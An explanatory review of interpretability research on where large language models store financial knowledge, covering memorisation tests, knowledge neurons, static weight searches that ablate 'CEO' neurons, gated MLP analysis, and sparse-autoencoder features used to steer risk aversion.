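# Where financial knowledge sits inside large language models: the evidence and its limits

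## What it means to say that knowledge sits somewhere in a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. That writing includes annual reports, market news, textbooks and regulations, so a trained model can answer many questions about finance without any document in the prompt. Knowledge localisation is the attempt to find which layers, units within a layer, or weights those answers depend on. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal workings of neural networks.

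The difficulty of locating knowledge in a network is older than language models. In its history of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton and others described how a network can spread one concept over many units. If a network stores what it has learned about a bank or a bond in that way, there may be no short answer to where that knowledge is.

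### What models know about finance

Asking models direct questions shows that they have at least some financial knowledge. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, put together 197,011 questions, each about one company's revenue in one year, covering 17,621 companies on US stock exchanges between 1980 and 2022. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure, and as a hallucination if it gave a number further off. Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, was right for 54.17% of companies in 2017 and for 6.32% in 1995.

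The odds of a correct answer from Llama-3-70B rose about 2.7 times with each tenfold increase in a company's market value. The odds of a hallucination also rose, by about a fifth. Both could rise because the model sometimes gave no number, and this happened less often for large companies.

The 10% margin is generous because a large company's revenue often changes by less than that from one year to the next, so a model could pass some of these questions with only a rough figure for the company's size. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) give stronger evidence of recall in *The Memorization Problem*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, little more than the name of an economic series and a date. For dates before the cutoff, its figures were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for US unemployment and 0.15 points for quarterly GDP growth. After the cutoff,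 the errors grew to 0.26 and 0.95 points. A skilled forecaster's errors would not jump this much at the cutoff, which suggests that the model was recalling the earlier figures from its training data.

Recall is also hard to prevent with instructions. The same economists told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters within its training data. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time. In another test, they removed the names, numbers, places and dates from an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year.

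Knowledge in the weights can affect a model's answers even when the prompt contains the relevant figures. Shah and colleagues showed GPT-4o several years of a company's revenue and asked for a forecast, then a recommendation to buy or sell. The model more often declined to choose for small companies and leaned towards "buy" for large ones.

The most obvious reason to find where financial knowledge sits in a model is to correct it. For example, a company appoints a new chief executive and the model keeps giving the old name. Retraining a large model to fix one name would cost more than it is worth, but changing a few weights would be cheap if someone knew which ones to change.

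Forecasting supplies another reason. Investors test a trading strategy by running it on past data, a procedure called a backtest, and a model that has memorised what the market did next will appear to forecast well. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this parametric look-ahead bias. Deleting the memorised outcomes from the weights would be the most direct fix, but they consider it impractical because each model would need separate unlearning for every stock and date, which could damage neighbouring knowledge. They correct the output instead. For each new token, their method runs the model once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out the memorised outcome, then subtracts part of the memory-driven scores. In the model that changed most, the average correction to simulated returns for 2010–2020 was −67.1%. The three larger models they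 tested performed about as before on 2025 data, which is consistent with the method removing memory without impairing analysis. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) also leaves the main model's weights unchanged, and trains small auxiliary models to make the correction.

Making a backtest more reliable does not strictly require locating the model's knowledge, but proving that the knowledge is gone is harder. As Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, a model that has forgotten a price and a model that has learned to withhold it can give identical answers, however many questions they are asked. An auditor who needs to tell the two apart has to examine the model's internals. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with GPT-4o, which is why work on location mostly uses models whose weights are public, such as Llama.

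### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. Suppose a model is given the prompt "The CEO of Acme is", where Acme is an invented company whose chief executive is named Jones. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens here might be "The", "CEO", "of", "Acme" and "is", though a rare company name often splits into several pieces. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

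These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward network"), and both blocks add their output to the vector. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer like this:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

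The running vector x is called the residual stream. Because the blocks only add to it, the final vector is a sum of contributions from every block, and researchers can ask how large each contribution is.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention block contains several heads. For each token, a head computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and copies in transformed versions of their vectors, weighted by relevance. In the Acme prompt, the model predicts the next token from the vector at "is", but the company's name came one token earlier. The model cannot produce the right name unless some head carries information from "Acme" to "is".

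The MLP block processes each token separately. In its simplest form it computes

MLP(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

K and V are matrices of weights, and f is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each term of the sum is one neuron, with an input vector kᵢ, called its key, and an output vector vᵢ, called its value. The neuron's activation, f(x·kᵢ), is large when the token's vector points in a similar direction to the key, and it determines how much of the value vector is added to the residual stream. Many recent models use a gated version of the block with a third matrix, as Zhang and colleagues note, so pairing one key with one value is a simplification for those models.

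After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "is" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If training on Acme's press releases succeeded, "Jones" gets the highest probability.

### Memories and knowledge neurons

The formula for the MLP block resembles a lookup table, which compares an input with a set of keys and returns the matching values. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) investigated this resemblance. MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, but most earlier research had looked at attention. The researchers randomly chose 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and, for each key, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most. Graduate students then searched the passages for patterns and found at least one for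 every key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards they were more often about meaning, such as passages on television shows.

The values showed a less clear pattern than the keys. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that followed the key's top passage. In the lower layers the two almost never matched. In the upper layers they matched for only 3.5% of neurons, though that is thousands of times the rate expected by chance. A typical input activated between a tenth and a half of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the whole block's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every single neuron in it.

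MLP blocks resemble memories, but their output is usually a blend of hundreds of entries, so any one neuron's value vector is unlikely to encode "Jones" by itself. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still treats the block as a sum of values that the input retrieves through keys.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went from patterns to individual facts. Their model was BERT, an early Google transformer that fills in blanks in sentences, in a version with 12 layers and 3,072 neurons per MLP block. A fact was a triple such as Ireland, capital, Dublin. To score a neuron for a fact, they raised its activation in steps from zero to its normal level aᵢ and added up how strongly P, the probability of the right answer, responded along the way:

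score(i) = aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(α·aᵢ)/∂aᵢ dα

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" selected the neurons with high attribution scores for a fact, then kept only those that recurred across different wordings of it, to discard neurons that react to phrasing or grammar. About four neurons per fact remained. People often repeat that number as a finding, but the paper adjusted its threshold until the average fell between two and five.

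Changing the activations of these few neurons gave more informative results. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen simply for being highly active lowered it by only 1.5%. The researchers also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' value vectors and adding a multiple of the new one's. The new answer became the model's top choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% when they did the same to randomly chosen neurons.

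That is a striking effect for about four neurons out of nearly 37,000. But zeroing them left most of the probability intact, and two out of three rewrites failed, so much of what supports these facts must lie elsewhere in the network. Later researchers also questioned whether the neurons are specific to facts at all.

### Four operations and two checks

Zeroing and rewriting are two of the operations on which the whole literature depends. The other two are probing and patching.

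A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents which companies are banks, a researcher could record the residual stream at the company's name for a thousand firms, train the probe on 800 of them and test it on the other 200. Without the held-out firms, the probe could succeed by learning the list of banks, which would reveal nothing about the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) states that probes can detect encoded information with little compute but give no causal guarantee, since the model may never use what the probe finds. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did something close to probing when they predicted inflation and unemployment from embeddings of sentences with the figure left out. An embedding is the vector that a model produces for a piece of text. They read the result as a sign of memorisation,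 but a vector that encoded little more than the date might also allow some of these predictions, because both series move slowly.

Ablation means switching off part of the model, usually by setting its activation to zero, and checking how the output changes. If "Jones" becomes less likely when a neuron is off, the neuron contributed to the answer on that prompt.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a second invented company, Birch, has a chief executive named Lindqvist. A researcher runs "The CEO of Acme is" and saves the vector at "Acme" after layer 10, then runs "The CEO of Birch is" and replaces the vector at "Birch" with the saved one. If the output switches from Lindqvist to Jones, the saved vector carried enough information to determine the answer. Causal tracing, a common method for locating facts, is a variant of this. The results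 depend on which prompts the researcher pairs, how much they copy and how they measure the change. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) therefore treats patching as evidence of a causal contribution under one set-up, not as a full account of how the model reaches its answer.

Ablation and patching last for a single run, while weight editing changes the stored weights, so its effect persists for every later prompt. Dai and colleagues edited a few value vectors. Later methods such as rank-one editing change a whole weight matrix, but in a mathematically restricted way.

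These interventions mean little without a comparison. One comparison is a random baseline, which applies the same intervention to equally many parts chosen at random. Damage almost anywhere in a network can lower its scores, so if zeroing 500 random neurons hurts the Acme answer as much as zeroing 500 selected ones, the researcher has located nothing. The other is a control task, which the intervention should leave intact if it is as specific as the researcher believes. After an edit to what the model stores about Acme's chief executive, it should still be able to name Birch's and to add. When Dai and colleagues erased the relation "place of birth" from BERT, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 106.6% on that relation and by 1.1% on others. The separation was less clean for "work location", where perplexity rose by 141.2% on the target relation and by 10.1%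 on others.

### Three claims that share one phrase

"Knowledge is localised" can mean at least three things. Representational localisation means that someone can read the knowledge from a small set of the model's parts. Causal localisation means that intervening on a small set of parts changes how the knowledge shows in the model's behaviour. Editable localisation means that changing a small region of the weights changes the knowledge and little else. Each can hold while another fails, so they are not three measurements of the same fact.

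Suppose a well-tested probe reads "Jones" from thirty neurons in layer 20, but the model still answers "Jones" when someone sets all thirty to zero, because the same information also reaches the output by another route. The knowledge was readable from those neurons, but the model didn't need them to answer.

A neuron's only effect might be to make a person's name more likely after phrases like "The CEO of". Setting it to zero would then lower the probability of "Jones", so the neuron would pass the causal test. But its activation would be the same for Acme and Birch, so no probe could recover either CEO's name from it. Editing it would not make sense either, because any change would affect every company in the same way. A control task with other companies would show that the neuron is not specific to Acme.

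Editing can also mislead, because a successful edit does not show whether the old association has been erased or only overridden, which is the same problem the auditor faced. Suppose Patel succeeds Jones at a company, and an engineer adjusts weights in one of the last layers until the model answers "Patel", without changing its answers about other companies. The old association may remain in earlier layers, where a probe would still find "Jones", and the new weights may only override it at the end.

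"Small" also needs a definition. Four neurons and one layer are both small parts of BERT, but the layer contains 3,072 MLP neurons as well as its attention heads. The choice of unit can also determine whether knowledge appears to sit in a small part of the model. When a network stores more features than it has neurons (superposition), a property that looks scattered across neurons may be compact in another description of the same activations.

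### Kinds of financial knowledge

The Acme prompt tests a fact about a company. Such facts suit the methods well because replacing the company changes the correct answer but leaves the rest of the sentence the same. Much of what a financial analyst would call knowledge has a different form.

Some financial knowledge is vocabulary. A model has to connect "haircut" with a reduction in the value of collateral when the text is about lending, and with a barber when it isn't. Concepts such as credit risk are broader. A report can describe a company that missed an interest payment and is negotiating with its banks without ever using the phrase "credit risk", and a model that has the concept should respond to that report much as it would to one that uses the phrase. Probes suit this kind of knowledge better than fact editing because there is no single answer to overwrite.

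To calculate a gross margin, the model takes revenue and cost from the prompt and applies a procedure supplied by its weights, probably one that runs through several layers. Applying a rule, such as when a company may book a sale as revenue, requires both recalling a condition and judging whether the case meets it. A finance exam tests a mix of facts, concepts, calculation and rules. If an ablation lowers the exam score, it could have removed facts or concepts, but it could equally have damaged arithmetic or general reading ability, and only control tasks can separate these possibilities.

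The kinds of knowledge also overlap. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a model judging the tone of a 2007 article on housing. Given what was known at the time, "optimistic" might be the best label, but training on the 2008 crisis can lead the model to answer "negative". A task that seems to need only a concept then also depends on remembered events.

Most of the classic localisation methods were developed on one-word facts. Dai and colleagues studied only answers that BERT could give as a single word. Even a fact as ordinary as a company's revenue usually takes several tokens to write.

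## Searching the weights for financial facts

To find knowledge neurons, Dai and colleagues had to run BERT many times for every fact. In *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to find financial knowledge by reading the weights alone. They searched each model for the neurons that best match the word "CEO", switched those neurons off and counted how many chief executives the model could still name. They call the search static because only the final count requires running the model.

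A static search covers every neuron with little computation, and its result doesn't depend on which prompts a researcher chooses. But it assumes that comparing a neuron's weights with a word's vector makes sense.

### How to compare a neuron with a word

A transformer takes its starting vectors from an embedding table, E, which has one entry for each item in the vocabulary. The keys and values of the MLP blocks have the same number of coordinates as these vectors, so researchers can calculate how similar a neuron is to a word. It is harder to establish whether that similarity means anything, but Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) argued in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* that it does.

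GPT-2, the model they mostly studied, multiplies the final residual stream by the same table E to get word scores. The stream is a sum that includes the value vectors, so multiplying a neuron's value vector by E shows which words that neuron makes more likely.

Keys need one more step, because a key never enters the residual stream and only affects the product x·k. Suppose E′ is a matrix that undoes E, so that EE′ leaves any vector unchanged. Then

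x·k = (xE)·(kE′ᵀ)

On the right, xE contains a score for how strongly the residual stream points towards each word, and kE′ᵀ contains the weight the key gives to each word. A key with a large weight on "CEO" would detect that word, or the idea behind it. In practice, Dar and colleagues replaced E′ with the transpose of E, because the short lists of top words from an exact inverse represented the vectors poorly.

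The derivation leaves out bias terms and the normalisation step around each block. Dar and colleagues justify leaving out normalisation by saying that it changes a vector's length but not its direction. This is only roughly true, because the usual version also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which can change the direction.

Their evidence that the approximation is good enough is mixed but encouraging. They compared weights to match the layers of two BERT models trained from different random starting points. After projection into word space, each layer tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model, while the matches looked random without the projection. But in a mid-sized GPT-2, the key and value shared at least 15 of their top 100 words in only about 5% of pairs, so searching the keys for a word will often turn up different neurons than searching the values.

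Dar and colleagues also tried a simple topic search. They averaged the embeddings of words such as "cm", "kg" and "inches", ranked the value vectors by their product with the average, and found neurons related to measurement. They gave examples from a few topics but did not switch the neurons off to see whether the model needed them. The Bloomberg group added that test and applied it to finance.

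### The CEO experiment

The query q is the model's own embedding of "CEO". For each key or value w, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity

cos(w, q) = (w·q) / (‖w‖ ‖q‖)

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths keeps very long vectors from dominating the ranking. They sorted all the units by this number, set the highest-ranked ones to zero and asked the model their questions. They repeated this with different numbers of units and compared each result with a random baseline.

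They removed keys and values separately, but zeroing either one has nearly the same effect on a neuron. The neuron contributes f(x·k)v to the block, which is zero if k or v is zero, apart from a possible bias term. The two searches do select different neurons. Searching the keys finds neurons that react to something like "CEO", while searching the values finds neurons that push the model towards producing the word "CEO".

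The main test used 500 pairs of companies and chief executives. Other tasks covered film directors, book authors, stock tickers (the short codes that identify listed companies), extracting tickers from text, and arithmetic with "0" as the query. The control task covered capital cities. The eight models ranged from a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters to BLOOM with 176 billion. At least half came from Meta's OPT family, including two versions with instruction tuning (further training on examples of following instructions).

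The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the removal of 2% of the keys. "Matched" keys are those closest to "CEO".

| Model | CEOs, matched keys removed | CEOs, random keys removed | Capitals, matched keys removed | Capitals, random keys removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 355M | 41 | 83 | 88 | 93 |
| OPT-1.3B | 19 | 87 | 98 | 97 |
| OPT-IML-1.3B (instruction-tuned) | 15 | 84 | 97 | 96 |
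| OPT-IML-Max-1.3B (instruction-tuned) | 12 | 86 | 96 | 97 |
| OPT-6.7B | 7 | 87 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 14 | 76 | 71 | 96 |
| OPT-66B | 24 | 90 | 82 | 82 |
| BLOOM-176B | 15 | 87 | 99 | 100 |

OPT-6.7B shows the clearest separation. Without the matched 2% of its keys, it kept 7% of its answers about chief executives and all of its answers about capitals. Removing 0.1% of the keys cut the CEO score to 69%, and removing 0.5% cut it to 29%. But 2% of this model's keys is about 10,000 neurons, far more than the four or so per fact that Dai and colleagues reported for BERT.

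The results were less regular for GPT-2, the smallest model. It scored 30% on CEOs with 0.5% of its keys removed, but 46% with 1% removed. GPT-NeoX-20B lost much of its knowledge of capitals as well as CEOs. Removing keys at random did not cause this loss.

Instruction tuning made little difference. The three versions of OPT-1.3B scored between 12% and 19% on CEOs after the targeted removal and between 84% and 87% after the random one. Targeted removal also affected other kinds of facts. In OPT-6.7B, removing 2% of the keys the same way left 11% of the answers about film directors, 31% of those about tickers and 44% of those about authors, while random removal left at least 93% in each case.

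### What the percentages are relative to

The scores are almost certainly percentages of the questions that the intact model answered correctly, not of all 500 pairs. GPT-2 still scored 98% on CEOs after a light random removal, and a model with 355 million parameters could hardly name nearly every chief executive on a list of 500 companies. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues do not state how many questions each intact model answered correctly.

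The arithmetic supports this. OPT-6.7B's CEO scores at 2% removal, for keys, values and attention, all fit a total of 166 questions. If that is the total, the model knew about a third of the chief executives before the removal, and a score of 7% means it could still name 12 of them. Its scores on capitals fit a total of 188.

Measuring from this starting point makes sense because a model cannot lose an answer it never had. It also means that a disturbance can only lower the score, and some of the original answers were probably close calls. The random baseline accounts for this. The small number of questions is a bigger problem. One of GPT-2's scores on authors is 85.71%, or six out of seven. In the CEO experiment, OPT-66B's scores on capitals are 81.82% and 72.73%, which correspond to nine and eight out of eleven. If the control for that model really had only eleven questions, it provides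 little evidence about side effects.

The random baseline averages five draws of neurons for models under 10 billion parameters but uses only one for larger models. A gap of more than 60 points, like the one on CEOs in all three of the largest models, is unlikely to come from an unlucky draw, but smaller differences between the large models are less reliable. Random draws also spread over the whole network, while the matched neurons cluster in certain layers, and damage to some layers may do more harm. Random neurons from the same layers, or the neurons closest to an unrelated word, would make a stricter comparison.

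### Which layers the matches came from

In the OPT models, the number of keys that matched a query peaked about a third of the way through the network and again in the last layer, most clearly in the larger versions. Many matching values were in the first and last layers, with few in between. In GPT-NeoX, matching keys were mostly in the first layers and matching values in the last. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compare some of these distributions to fingerprints of the model.

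These counts show where neurons resemble a word, but they don't measure how much each layer contributes to the model's answers. The residual stream starts out as a token embedding and ends as the vector that the model compares with its vocabulary. A search based on word vectors could therefore find more matches near both ends of the network, wherever the knowledge is. That would not explain the peak a third of the way through OPT. Removing the matched neurons from one layer at a time would show whether those at the peak contribute more to the answers than those in other layers.

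The same search worked less well on attention weights. Removing the units it selected hurt the target task more than the control in only about half of the cases. In the ticker experiment, removing the selected 2% of attention units from OPT-6.7B left 97% of the ticker answers intact, the same as random removal. In GPT-2, removing the attention units selected for "CEO" reduced the CEO score to 19%, but the capitals score fell further, to 14%. The researchers note that this fits earlier evidence that facts are stored mainly in MLP blocks. Attention was also harder to test, because random removals there did a lot of damage and their effects varied widely between draws.

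### How specific the effect is

Capitals are an easy control for a search about chief executives because the two subjects have little in common. A method could pass the test by finding neurons for business in general. In an appendix, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues used the other tasks as controls for the five smaller models. Removing the 2% of keys closest to "CEO" lowered scores by up to about 50 points on tickers, compared with around 10 on capitals. They still consider the method effective because the CEO score fell by 80 to 90 points in most models.

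The reverse test, a search for ticker neurons, gave a less favourable result. It lowered scores on CEO questions by up to about 70 points and the ticker score itself by 69 points in OPT-6.7B and 79 in OPT-1.3B, so by this measure the neurons it found matter about as much for naming chief executives as for naming tickers. The searches for directors and authors affected each other's scores in a similar way. The experiment is good evidence that some neurons matter more for questions about companies than for questions about countries, but much weaker evidence that chief executives and tickers have separate neurons.

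Searching the values instead of the keys failed more seriously. Removing the 2% of values closest to "CEO" left OPT-6.7B unable to name a single chief executive, but the model also kept only three of its 188 answers about capitals (1.6%). Random removal left 99% of them. Judged by the CEO score alone, this would have looked like the most successful ablation in the study.

A second case study, on offensive language, had a similar problem. The researchers used the average embedding of 24 offensive words as the query and removed about 1% of the values. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11 to 15 in a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and from 9 to 64 in OPT-6.7B, so the larger model became much worse at ordinary text. The researchers suggest that larger models may encode broad language concepts less sparsely, or that the method of building the query does not work at that size. An unsuitable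 average cannot fully explain the problem, because the collapse on capitals came from a one-word query. Model size alone cannot explain it either, because removing the ticker-matched values from the same model left the score on capitals at 100%.

### Recognising the question or storing the answer

If a neuron stores the fact that Jones runs Acme, its value vector should make "Jones" more likely. There is no reason for it to point towards "CEO", which is already in the question. A search for "CEO" among the values would therefore miss this neuron, and a search among the keys would find it only if it responds to the word "CEO" as well as to the company. The best matches may instead be like the neuron in the earlier example, which responds to "The CEO of" in the same way for every company. If so, the model could still produce the names after those neurons are removed.

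In the smaller models, removing 2% of the matched keys left 19% of the answers intact in OPT-1.3B and 41% in GPT-2. Removing 2% of the matched values left 32% and 71%. Both operations silence whole neurons, so the neurons that react to "CEO" seem to matter more than those that produce the word.

Research on activations offers more direct evidence that such neurons exist. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two Llama-2 models prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is?" along with prompts about 11 other relations, including company headquarters. They looked for units in the MLP blocks whose activity distinguished one relation from the others, and switched off the 3,000 that did this best, out of about 836,000 in the smaller model. They then tested the model on 50 facts per relation that they had not used to select the units. Accuracy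 fell for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random units changed little.

The test used different companies from those used to select the units, so the units cannot have stored only names for the original companies. Liu and colleagues conclude that the units respond to the relation itself. Their questions about headquarters are a closer control than questions about capital cities because they also concern companies. Switching off the CEO units slightly improved the answers about headquarters, which is stronger evidence of specificity than the Bloomberg group's result with tickers. Most of the units were in the middle layers rather than at the two ends of the network, but the models and selection methods differ too much for this to contradict the Bloomberg group's findings.

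For eleven CEO questions, the model could still answer after Liu and colleagues removed the top 1,000 units, but not after they removed the top 3,000. Removing only the additional 2,000 changed just two of the eleven answers. The model's ability to answer depended on the two groups together, so the cut-off at 3,000 is weak evidence of how many units the relation involves.

A few additions to the Bloomberg experiment would help separate recognition from storage. A researcher could write "Jones is the CEO of Acme" in the prompt and then ask who the CEO is. If the ablated model still failed, its problem would be with the question rather than its memory of the name. Asking "Who runs Acme?" would show whether the damage extends to questions that don't contain the query word "CEO". Searching for "Jones" instead of "CEO" would test whether a static search can find an individual fact.

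The study supports a broad kind of causal localisation, because a small share of the neurons has a large effect on whether a model can name chief executives. It did not read any names from those neurons or replace one name with another, so it does not establish representational or editable localisation.

### Models with gated MLP blocks

The Bloomberg group left out Llama, although it was already widely used, because the method of Dar and colleagues does not directly support its MLP blocks. These blocks are of the gated kind:

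MLP(x) = W_out(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x))

Here σ is a simple function and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers item by item. Each neuron now has two vectors that read from the residual stream, one in W_gate and one in W_in, so there is no longer a single key to compare with "CEO". A third vector, in W_out, writes to the stream.

A neuron's effect also depends on how its three vectors line up. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts gated neurons into six classes on this basis. Neurons in one class, which it calls depletion neurons, remove the direction of their gate vector from the residual stream. If that direction represented "CEO", a search of the gate vectors for "CEO" would rank the neuron highly, even though the neuron weakens that signal.

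Researchers can still search the output vectors alone. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes earlier work by Hong and colleagues, who found neurons in Llama-2-7B whose output vectors strongly promote the words of one concept. Ablating them made the model worse at producing knowledge about that concept.

Most neurons mix several concepts, however, and Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method to separate them without running the model. It starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors, w, and looks for a nearby direction v that concentrates on a few words. To measure concentration they multiply v by the model's output table, which gives a score z for every word, and calculate the kurtosis of the scores, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme. The method minimises

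L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term, weighted by λ, rewards concentration, and the rest penalises directions that stray from the original neuron. After each search, the researchers mask the words that stood out and search again, 50 times per vector. They call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

They tested the method on randomly chosen neurons from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Removing one channel from a gate vector brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts that matched the channel and left it almost unchanged on others. For output vectors, they had the model describe the vector's content. Removing a channel cut the frequency of the words associated with it by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel from the same neuron raised their frequency by 14% to 24%.

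If neurons in the OPT models are similarly mixed, some of the damage to answers about tickers and capitals may have come from switching off whole neurons that only partly matched "CEO". The search could also have missed neurons that encode "CEO" among many other concepts, because those concepts would pull the neuron's vector away from the query. Avrahamy and colleagues studied neurons in general and did not test financial questions. Applying their method to finance would mean searching a Llama model for channels that match "CEO", removing only those channels, and then asking the model for both chief executives and tickers.

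## Reading financial concepts from activations

To see which concepts are active when a model reads a particular news story, researchers have to record its activations as it runs, because a search of the weights cannot show this. Most neurons mix several concepts, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Several studies of financial text therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the model's activations as a short list of active features.

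### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input is r, the residual stream at one token after one chosen layer. The encoder turns r into a much longer vector z, with one entry per feature, and the decoder rebuilds r from z:

z = f(W_enc·r + b_enc)

r̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The function f turns negative or small numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive activation. Each feature j has a direction dⱼ, which is column j of W_dec, and the rebuilt vector is a sum of these directions weighted by the activations. The arithmetic resembles that of a simple MLP block, with the encoder's rows as keys and the decoder's columns as values. But the autoencoder is separate from the language model and doesn't change its weights.

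Training minimises

L = ‖r − r̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty that grows with the number of active features or with their total activation, and λ sets its weight. The penalty makes the autoencoder describe each vector using a few features out of many thousands. Otherwise, it could reproduce r and leave the concepts as mixed as before. If the model represents concepts as directions, and any one text involves only a few of them, minimizing the two terms together should give each common concept its own feature.

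The training loss doesn't refer to meaning, so the features start out unlabeled. To label a feature, researchers usually have another language model describe what the passages that activate it most have in common. They can test the description by having a model use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, has an entry for feature 26952 at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini labelled it "terms related to finance and financial services". The feature raises the scores of words such as "banking", "securities" and "Sachs", and is active on 0.055% of tokens in a sample of general text. It seems to mark text as financial, which is very different from storing a fact about a bank.

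### Sorting features into financial topics

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, used an autoencoder that Google DeepMind had trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, about halfway through the model's 42 layers. Most of its 131,072 features have nothing to do with finance. Instead of labelling them all, the economists chose 46 topics, such as leverage, monetary policy and risk aversion, and had GPT write short phrases about each one in the style of a financial journalist. They ran the phrases through Gemma and gave each feature j a score for each topic k:

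s_kj = A_kj · π_kj

A_kj is the feature's average activation on phrases about the topic, and π_kj is the topic's share of the feature's above-average activation. A feature therefore scores high on a topic only if it responds strongly to that topic and less to the others. They assigned each feature to its highest-scoring topic, then dropped the weakest features and those that responded to about ten topics or more. This left 7,278 features, or 5.6% of the total.

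All of the phrases were about finance or economics, which weakens the selection. A feature for caution of any kind would respond more to phrases about risk aversion than to phrases about tariffs, so it could be selected without being specific to finance. This seems to have happened with the feature the economists later used for risk aversion, which Neuronpedia labels "avoidance and caution in various contexts". Phrases about cooking or sport would have been a useful control.

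To check the labels, Chen and colleagues artificially activated the top features of each topic and asked the model for three concepts from finance or economics. The features for derivatives produced words such as "option" and "straddle", while those for governance produced "board" and "succession". The words matched the label for nearly every topic. These matches are evidence that the features affect the output as expected, although the prompt had already limited the answers to finance or economics.

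The economists then gave the model *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021 and asked whether each would raise or lower one of 14 economic variables. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the answer:

cⱼ = Σ zⱼ · ∂ℓ/∂zⱼ

The sum runs over the tokens, and ℓ is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "increase" to that of "decrease". A feature contributes only if it is active and the answer is sensitive to it. For forecasts of business investment, corporate finance features accounted for 61% of the total contribution. For the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds, financial markets features accounted for 31% and macroeconomic features for 28%. These figures are estimated from slopes, and the researchers did not confirm them by switching the features off.

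The model's own account of its reasoning was a poor substitute for measuring each topic's contribution. When the researchers asked it to weight the 46 topics by importance, its weights did not correlate significantly with the measured contributions for four of the 14 variables.

The paper also presents the features as a map of the model's "brain", on which different regions activate for different questions. In one example, an article reports that the bank BNY Mellon has lost a client and is cutting jobs. A question about the S&P 500 mainly activated features for passive investing, and a question about employment activated features for human resources. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm that drew the map used the topic labels to place each feature, so the regions are not a finding.

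The order of the prompt also limits what the example can show. The question comes after the article, and attention in Gemma can't reach later tokens, so the activations on the article's words must be the same for both questions. Activations can differ only from the name of the variable onwards, where the model may pick out different parts of the article for each question.

### Steering risk aversion, forecasts and sentiment

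Steering changes a feature's activation and leaves the prompt alone. Chen and colleagues added a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token of the prompt:

r′ = r + α·dⱼ

In the first test, the model had to choose between US Treasuries and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. As α rose for the risk-aversion feature, the model became gradually more likely to choose Treasuries. Telling the model to be "10%" or "20%" more risk-averse produced sudden jumps instead, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern.

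The researchers also used two control questions whose answers risk aversion should not affect. One asked the model to choose between two equally risky projects worth $12 million and $7 million, and the other asked what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise. The model answered both correctly at every steering strength the researchers tried, but strong enough instructions in the prompt made it choose wrongly.

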